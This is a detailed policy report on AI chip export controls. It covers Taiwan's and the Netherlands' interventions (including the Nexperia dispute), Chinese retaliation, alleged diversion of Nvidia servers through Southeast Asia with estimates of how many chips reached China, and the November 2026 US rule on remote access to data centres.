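As of October 2026, sending AI chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan. Officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American law, and prosecutors had to look for another offence under Taiwanese law. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American rules, not Taiwanese ones.

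In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list, so Taiwanese companies now need a government licence to send them controlled goods. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston had found no ally that had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies in this way. Beijing condemned Taiwan's move, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

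The listing probably had a limited effect on Huawei's supply of advanced chips, because TSMC already could not sell to it directly. It mattered more for Taiwanese suppliers of materials and equipment. It would not have stopped the best-known evasion, in which the Chinese designer Sophgo ordered chips from TSMC and passed them to Huawei. SMIC went on to make five-nanometre-class processors. In August 2026 a Taiwanese researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) urged the government to review companies that Washington had listed before 2022 and Taiwan had missed, but not to copy every American listing automatically.

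In October 2026 Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that the government would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its control list, partly to meet commitments in its trade agreement with the United States. Unlicensed shipments to China would then become a crime, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, but Kung gave no start date. Tom's Hardware reports a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500. The fine is small compared with the value of the servers, so deterrence would have to come mainly from the prison term. Taiwanese leaders have been uneasy about restricting the industry behind the island's stock market boom, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026).

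Taiwan has also tried using chip export controls to win a diplomatic dispute. South Africa, which has no formal relations with Taiwan, had downgraded the status of Taiwan's representative office and wanted it to move from Pretoria to Johannesburg. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need permission to send 47 kinds of chip-related products to South Africa. Two days later it suspended the plan after South Africa asked for talks.

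Taiwan's threat led South Africa to negotiate, but at that point it had not changed the office's status. Taiwan had less leverage than its share of advanced chips suggests. South Africa mainly needs ordinary chips, which it can also buy from distributors in other countries, and it mines much of the world's platinum and palladium, which chipmakers use. Taiwan also had to consider its reputation as a reliable supplier, on which its silicon shield depends.

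### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, sells transistors, diodes and other simple parts that carmakers and electronics companies buy in huge numbers. Although it does not make AI chips, its dispute with its Chinese owner is the hardest test so far of what happens when a producing country intervenes directly in a chip company.

Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but sent them to Asia for packaging and testing. About 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

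On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), his order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business and staff for a year. He could also block or reverse company decisions, though ordinary production could continue. The government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech, of improperly transferring money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. It feared that Europe could lose access to Nexperia's chips in an emergency.

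The day before the order, the United States extended its Entity List restrictions, which already covered Wingtech, to companies majority-owned by listed firms. Dutch court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Zhang would probably have to leave before Nexperia could get an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) confirms that the government was seeking the exemption.

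A separate case began when some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In October 2025 the court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote and put all but one of Wingtech's Nexperia shares under a trustee. Wingtech's holding company kept the remaining share so that it could still attend shareholder meetings and receive information. The court said on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, that the minister's order played no role in its decision.

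China responded in early October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The chips cost very little, but cars cannot run without them, and carmakers need time to test and approve replacements. Shortages appeared within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico.

In a trade deal with Washington, China agreed to let chip shipments resume. Karremans then suspended his order on 19 November, calling this a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill. China's ban had helped to reverse the minister's decision in 50 days. But the court's measures stayed in place, since a minister cannot give up a court ruling in negotiations as he can his own order, and Wingtech did not get its company back.

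#### Two companies with one name

Nexperia remained split after the export ban eased. Its Dutch management had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a dispute over payment, and the Chinese unit no longer accepted that management's authority. The Chinese unit had packaging plants but no wafers of its own, and the Dutch side could no longer use the company's largest packaging plant for its wafers.

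Nexperia's Chinese unit began seeking new wafer suppliers in the last quarter of 2025. By the end of March 2026 it was working with Chinese manufacturers on 12-inch wafers, which yield 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as 8-inch wafers. In July and August it gradually reached "risk production", early manufacturing before a process is fully proven, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The unit's head expected its three main product lines to have a fully domestic supply chain by the end of the year.

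Chinese state media presented this as a complete success. Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, reported the unit's claim that it had reached mass production in less than 11 months. Risk production is a more modest step than mass production. Industry insiders also told Yicai Global that competitors had probably taken some of the unit's market share in the meantime. Still, a Chinese company replaced European wafers for at least some products in under a year.

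The Dutch side also kept operating. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, up 9.3% on the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That was roughly three-quarters of the whole company's average quarterly revenue in 2025, which was about $510 million ($2.04 billion for the year). The Dutch side also booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

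Wingtech suffered more. Its revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, presumably because it could no longer count most of Nexperia's sales as its own, and its shares fell more than 70% during the year.

#### Conflicting court orders

In 2026 the dispute moved into the courts of both countries. The table draws on Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* and *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

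| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Amsterdam | The Enterprise Chamber orders an investigation of Nexperia's management and keeps its earlier measures |
| May | Dongguan | Wingtech sues for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control |
| August | Dongguan | The court freezes about 2.1 billion yuan in assets of Nexperia and its equipment unit, and their stakes in Chinese subsidiaries |
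| Early November | Dongguan | The court bars six respondents from selling Nexperia shares or disposing of certain intellectual property |
| Early November | Amsterdam | Nexperia sues Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units for a reported $2 billion |
| 11 November | Amsterdam | The Enterprise Chamber orders Wingtech to withdraw its May claims and not to enforce the November order from China, with penalties of up to €300 million |

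Wingtech says it will appeal the last ruling and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. It has warned that anyone who helps breach the Chinese orders could face liability there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. Managers with business in both countries may therefore be unable to obey both courts. Wingtech is also seeking $8 billion from the Dutch state, though legal experts doubt it will win that much, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*.

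The court-appointed managers proposed letting Wingtech keep the Chinese business while outside investors took a majority of the rest. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The proposal would have made the split permanent, an outcome the Dutch intervention was partly meant to prevent.

#### What carries over to AI chips

The Chinese unit's quick recovery is weak evidence about AI chips, because many factories can make wafers for simple transistors, whereas no Chinese company can yet replace EUV machines or match TSMC's most advanced plants. The Goods Availability Act is meant to keep goods available, so a government that wanted to withhold a product would use export licences instead.

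The location of factories matters for AI hardware too. Dutch law gave the minister power over Nexperia's headquarters, but China controlled what left the Dongguan plant. Samsung and SK hynix face a similar risk because Beijing could block shipments from their memory plants in China if Seoul restricted exports to the country. ASML is less exposed because it assembles its lithography machines in the Netherlands, although it has staff and customers in China.

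The Nexperia case also shows that a shortage of a cheap part can stop production of an expensive product. AI servers need ordinary power chips as well as processors and memory, and a shortage of power chips could delay them. Manufacturers can usually replace a power chip supplier more quickly than they could replace TSMC, but a few weeks' disruption can still be costly when every server already has a buyer.

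### How China retaliates

China's 2020 Export Control Law lets the government require export licences for almost any product on national security grounds. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 added a list of restricted foreign buyers and a power to control foreign goods made with Chinese technology, similar to the American foreign direct product rule. The 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the government freeze the assets of foreign companies and people, and forbid Chinese firms to deal with them.

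Chinese officials have used these tools mostly against American companies, but they have also threatened producers that follow Washington. Tan Jian, then China's ambassador to the Netherlands, warned that China "won't just swallow this" as the Dutch moved closer to the American controls. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rules on lithography machines, China announced that gallium and germanium exports to any country would require a licence.

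The effect of those licences on the Netherlands is hard to see. Taiwan is a clearer case because it lost all its direct supply of germanium from China. TSMC still kept expanding, which suggests that it had stocks or other sources, or needed little of the metal. Mineral controls can raise costs for some buyers without stopping the production of advanced chips.

Controls on rare earth metals have done more visible damage. In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them. The requirement applied worldwide, so it also disrupted companies outside the dispute between China and the United States. The Japanese carmaker Suzuki stopped making one of its models for lack of parts, and some European suppliers shut production lines.

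China has used its anti-foreign-sanctions law against a third country's company at least once. In October 2025 it banned Chinese firms from dealing with five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, because they had helped an American investigation of China's shipping industry. Beijing suspended the ban a month later as part of its trade truce with Washington. The damage was mostly a brief fall in Hanwha's share price, but other South Korean companies learned that their American business could make them targets in China.

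In January 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for any use that would strengthen Japan's military. It was responding to remarks about Taiwan by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, not to Japan's chip controls. The ban also gives Chinese officials a reason to question many civilian orders, since Japanese buyers may have to prove that their products have no military use.

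Some of the costliest retaliation has involved no formal export control. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, Chinese authorities closed most of the supermarkets that the South Korean company Lotte ran in China, and Chinese group tours to South Korea stopped. The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimated South Korea's losses in 2017 at 8.5 trillion won (about $7.5 billion). China kept buying South Korean memory chips because its electronics factories needed them.

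## Transit countries and the diversion of chips

Transit countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand handle hardware that others made and sold. Their officials may see little more than a customs declaration, whereas a producing country can stop a shipment at the factory. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip from its declared buyer or destination to a prohibited one. American prosecutors allege that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware has reached China this way through Southeast Asia. However, much of the trade that looks suspicious in company accounts is lawful.

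### What counts as diversion

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sells a rack of AI chips to a cloud company's Singapore office, for use in a data centre in Malaysia. If the rack passes through Singapore's port on the way, that is transshipment, which is lawful as long as the declared destination is the real one. If the rack goes straight to Malaysia and only the bill goes to Singapore, the seller may record the sale as Singaporean revenue although no chip went there. If a company in Shanghai then rents the rack's computing power over the network, the chips stay in Malaysia, whereas diversion means that the rack itself goes on to Shanghai.

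In the third quarter of 2024, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but chips physically delivered there accounted for less than 1%. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, gave both numbers to Parliament, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). Nvidia put the share delivered to Singapore at under 2% for the whole fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*.

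The gap is poor evidence of smuggling, since global companies often buy through one regional office. Smuggling is still possible, because a buyer with a Singapore address can divert a shipment that never passes through Singapore. Nvidia's accounts no longer help settle the question, as the company now sorts its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. On that basis, the United States, Taiwan and China made up 98% of sales in fiscal 2026, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*.

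### Singapore's fraud prosecutions

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers weapons and dual-use goods on lists that follow the Wassenaar Arrangement and three similar groups. Exporters of listed goods need a permit. According to *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*, a customs presentation (Feroz, 2025), many goods in transit can pass through a free trade zone without one if they leave within 21 days by air or 45 days by sea. Goods on two special lists or meant for weapons of mass destruction do not qualify. The American controls on AI chips are not part of the Wassenaar Arrangement or the other three regimes, and Singapore does not enforce them.

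The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, defended this position in the same parliamentary debate. He argued that any of the world's 200 or so countries could write its own export controls, and that Singapore has no duty to enforce them all. As a small state, it depends on multilateral rules and wants to be able to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington. The argument is consistent, but American controls matter more to Singapore than most others do, because its data centres need American chips. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025) accordingly told companies to take other countries' controls into account. In October 2025 the customs service also told traders to declare the brand, model and end use of their goods in full.

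Prosecutors have used fraud law instead. American rules require suppliers to check who will use their servers. A buyer in Singapore who lies to a supplier about the users may commit fraud under Singaporean law, whether or not Singapore enforces the American rules.

The main case began with an anonymous tip-off, which led police to raid 22 locations and charge three men in February 2025. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. They allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three executives of the Aperia Group, a Singapore business, conspired to falsely tell Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Police also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Two other companies bought 917 of the servers, worth more than US$100 million,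 according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. The two companies and their alleged manager are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

The authorities say that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips and that they went on to Malaysia. Whether they then went to China is harder to establish. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said "We have no visibility beyond our borders" and asked both Malaysia and the United States for information (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Relying on fraud law has this weakness because proving that someone lied about a destination usually takes evidence from the destination. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that when each country runs its own export control regime, circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between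 them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents space in Malaysian data centres through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Journalists reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies the allegations, and the missing 50,000 or so could be somewhere other than China.

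Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 because they suspected that servers declared as exports to Malaysia had gone elsewhere. BIS officials inspected Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, and the Singaporean authorities say they learned of Washington's interest in the company through that inspection. The two governments had apparently been investigating the same firm separately.

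The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore repeatedly asked American agencies to help it get records from Supermicro, a Californian server maker, but received little help. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the declarations. They gave her a warning for playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

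The case became a political scandal in November 2026, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang. American authorities suspected her of helping China evade the chip controls. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because his government had no credible evidence and no foreign request to investigate. Three days later his ministry said it was checking whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country (The Korea Times, *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, 2026). Washington then blacklisted several companies affiliated with Megaspeed.

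On 30 November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre had the same serial numbers as one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Seventy-two chips are a small share of the 50,000 that may be missing, but in this case both ends of the route are known. Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with Alice Huang, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says that it had every required export permit and that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations.

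### Supermicro and the Bangkok firm

In the largest alleged diversion, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a sales manager and a contractor in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced two arrests and described the third man as a fugitive. Prosecutors allege that servers worth about $2.5 billion went to a Southeast Asian buyer, identified only as "Company-1", and that more than $500 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.

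In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the case, identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI programme, and named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba says that it has no business ties with OBON or Supermicro and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. The indictment does not name OBON, though later accounts sometimes treat the identification as official.

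In another case involving the region, American investigators in October 2026 arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracing chips, notes that in such cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the chips have usually been running in China for some time.

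### Permits in Malaysia and Thailand

In March 2025 Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). That July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips from or through its territory. This rule goes further than Singapore's law because it applies to American AI chips by name. Lying to customs about such shipments is also a serious offence.

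The permit rule covers chips leaving the country, but importers need no licence to bring them in, so officials have no list to check departures against. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for the names of Nvidia's buyers. Gigabyte delivered its rack after the permit rule took effect, so whoever sent it on to Shanghai should have applied for a permit.

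Thailand appears to have done less than Malaysia or Singapore. Fulcrum's analysis of the region's responses, *The US-China AI Chip War*, describes Malaysia's permits and Singapore's established controls but mentions no Thai equivalent, and it presents Thailand as more exposed. It argues that several Southeast Asian regulators lack the technical staff to trace who ultimately owns a buyer, particularly when the owners use layers of holding companies in the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong. Malaysia's missing import records seem to support this. Political will also matters, since Malaysia announced its investigation of Speedmatrix only after the scandal broke.

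### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has a direct count of diverted chips, so researchers estimate the number from cases and market reports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

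Epoch AI estimated this total in two ways. The researchers first added up the public allegations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced that number to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived in China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Their median guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diversion is detected. This gave a median of 530,000.

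The estimate depends largely on the detection rate. A median of 530,000 chips, with a quarter detected, implies that roughly 130,000 of the publicly alleged chips really arrived. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million if investigators had found 10% of the trade, and about 160,000 if they had found 80%. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged chips, and no court has yet established the amount for either company.

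The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. This gives a median of 700,000 chips. The published figure is the average of the two estimates. Averaging narrows the range, which is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but both rely partly on the same press investigations.

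Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) drew on grey-market reports and found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate through 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

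| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of a typical seller, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

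Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of it may be ordinary servers, and two countries' trade statistics seldom match exactly. Even so, the gap makes it unlikely that smuggling through Malaysia was trivial.

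### The bargaining power of a transit country

The United States needs the governments of transit countries to help enforce its export controls. It can forbid a sale, but once a server is in a Malaysian warehouse, only local officials can routinely search the building, demand customs records or arrest the owner. The Gigabyte rack reached China even though it had export permits. In principle, a transit country could therefore ask for something in return for its help.

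The United States and the transit countries need each other's help, though. Singapore could not get Supermicro's records without American agencies, and Malaysia wants Nvidia's list of buyers. Washington and the companies know who bought what, but tracing where it went takes information from the transit countries. A government that withheld its information would also make its own investigations harder.

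Transit trade is also easy to move. Most of the chips that Nvidia billed to Singapore never went there, so customers could have Nvidia bill an office elsewhere. Servers can travel through another port, so Singapore is much easier to bypass than the Netherlands. Rerouting can also work against the United States, because smugglers can switch ports as easily as legitimate traders can.

The United States can also restrict the trade without the agreement of transit countries' governments. When it imposed a licence requirement on five countries in November 2026, Nvidia told partners including Dell and Supermicro to suspend deliveries to the region, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). In early December it instructed server suppliers to halt shipments immediately, according to the same outlet's *Washington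 Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026).

The transit countries' responses suggest that they care much more about the chips they use than the chips they forward. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could manage the loss of some transshipment and was more concerned about supplies for local companies and data centres. He offered to help the United States check companies in Singapore. The next day the two governments announced that they would work on practical arrangements for "trusted access", so far the clearest sign of the United States offering anything in return.

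Malaysia has more to lose because it hosts far more data centres. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the new restrictions could at worst take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade ministry had earlier described Malaysia as neutral on unilateral sanctions, according to Bernama, the state news agency. By the end of November 2026 the government had told data centres with advanced chips to follow the American rules and promised to tell operators not to serve the blacklisted firms. Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States also has a clause on aligning with American export controls. Opposition members of parliament fear the clause could draw the country into disputes with China, its largest trading partner.

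Some members of Congress want chips to report their own location, which would make a transit country's cooperation even less valuable. Until chips can do this, the United States will need local inspectors to check whether a server is where its buyer said it would be.

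## Host countries and remote access to computing power

Remote access is the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network, so knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it. A Chinese developer can train a model on Nvidia processors in Malaysia without any of them crossing a border. Countries like Malaysia provide the land, electricity and permits for these data centres. Until November 2026, most companies in the business believed renting out chips this way was legal.

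### How a chip in Malaysia serves a developer in China

The developer sends its software and training data to the data centre. The chips there adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the developer copies the finished weights home. The training data is far larger than the finished weights. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives holding about 4.8 petabytes of training data. Sending that much over a steady connection of one gigabit per second would take 444 days. Sending back a finished model of one terabyte would take a little over two hours.

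The engineers' company had rented about 300 servers. If each held the usual eight chips, the company could use roughly 2,400 processors that it could not legally have bought. Running a trained model remotely is even easier than training one, because questions and answers are mostly short text.

### How much of China's computing power is abroad

Counting rented chips directly would require data centres' customer records, which host governments generally lack. As of late November 2026, operators had given Malaysia's trade ministry no details about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

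An indirect estimate can start from the chips inside China. Epoch AI's estimate that diverted chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies also rent R H100-equivalents abroad, the rented share of everything they use is

Share = R ÷ (2,000,000 + R)

| Rented abroad (H100-equivalents) | Share of Chinese companies' computing power |
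|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 9% |
| 500,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 33% |

Megaspeed's size gives a rough sense of which rows are plausible. If Chinese customers rented all of the roughly 86,000 processors that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites, the share from this company alone would be about 4% with H200s and about 9% with the newer B200s, which have 2.3 times the TPP. The true total is probably higher because other companies also rent to Chinese customers, though some of Megaspeed's customers may not be Chinese. Reaching a third would take nearly 12 companies of Megaspeed's size using H200s.

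The largest Chinese firms may rely heavily on foreign data centres. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend about $5.5 billion that year on AI chips in China and $6.8 billion, or 55% of the total, on computing power abroad. ByteDance disputed the figures, and a one-year budget does not show how many chips a company already uses. But a dollar spent abroad buys more computing power, because Nvidia's best chips are available there.

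### Why renting appeared to be legal

American export law covers goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing power sends its customer none of these. BIS took this position in an advisory opinion in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether a Malaysian data centre that rented chips to such a company was holding them "for" that company. In 2025 BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, issued that January, which would have limited some of this business.

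On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). BIS had lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority. The bill had not become law by November.

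The November rule goes ahead without that authority. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered chips in any data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments contestable. A court might distinguish shipping a chip, which BIS clearly regulates, from the service of renting it out, which BIS had told companies it did not regulate. Data centre operators outside the United States have the strongest reason to ask for that distinction, because many of them never shipped anything.

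### The worldwide control on data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

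Under the rule's main provision, a seller needs a licence to send AI chips or servers to a data centre in any foreign country if the seller knows that the site gives "covered companies" access to more than 12 million TPP. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. Being aware that such access is highly probable counts as knowledge. BIS reviews applications case by case.

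National Law Review converts the threshold into common products:

| Product | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small amount for a modern data centre. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts, whereas 95 servers with eight H200s each draw about one megawatt before cooling. The 300 servers in the Malaysian case would be about three times the limit if they held H100s. A cluster under the limit could still train a large AI model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, whose peak arithmetic speed is about the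 same as the H200's. A cluster of 757 H200s, one fewer than would trigger the rule, could supply that in about five months.

#### Linked sites and main users

The limit applies to the total computing power that covered companies receive at a site, so two Chinese customers with 400 H200s each would together exceed it. It also applies to the total across "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system, including over digital connections.

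A smaller site can still need a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. If a data centre has 400 H200s and rents 300 of them to a Chinese company, that company uses well under 12 million TPP but more than half of the site's computing power.

#### Customer checks

BIS expects a chip seller to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

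The checks go beyond the customers who sign the contracts. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers customers outside the D:5 countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A Singaporean start-up that rents chips to build a model for a firm in Shenzhen could count towards the limit.

The rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving covered companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips.

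#### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue to do so without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. BIS may therefore be relying mainly on operators' fear of losing access to the next generation of chips.

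The rule exempts computing power that covered companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on sites such as online shops and social media. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, so a Chinese company could use foreign chips to choose which videos its users see but not to run a chatbot. The provider must report the arrangement to BIS, but an inspector would find it hard to verify how the chips are used, because the same chips can do both jobs at different times.

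The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Texas, where American authorities can inspect the site. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

### Licences for five countries and the UAE

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS judges that these countries carry an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the State Department or the National Security Adviser. Officials review applications case by case. They consider American security interests, the quality of the country's export controls and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review.

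Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the destination, and the quantity and performance of the chips. The country licence and the data centre control apply separately.

| Destination of the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia, with only Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
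| An American company's data centre in Malaysia, with no covered customers | No, but the supplier must report each month |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia that rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the customer |
| A German company's data centre in Frankfurt that rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the customer |
| A German company's data centre in Frankfurt that rents 300 of its 5,000 H200s to a Chinese company | No |

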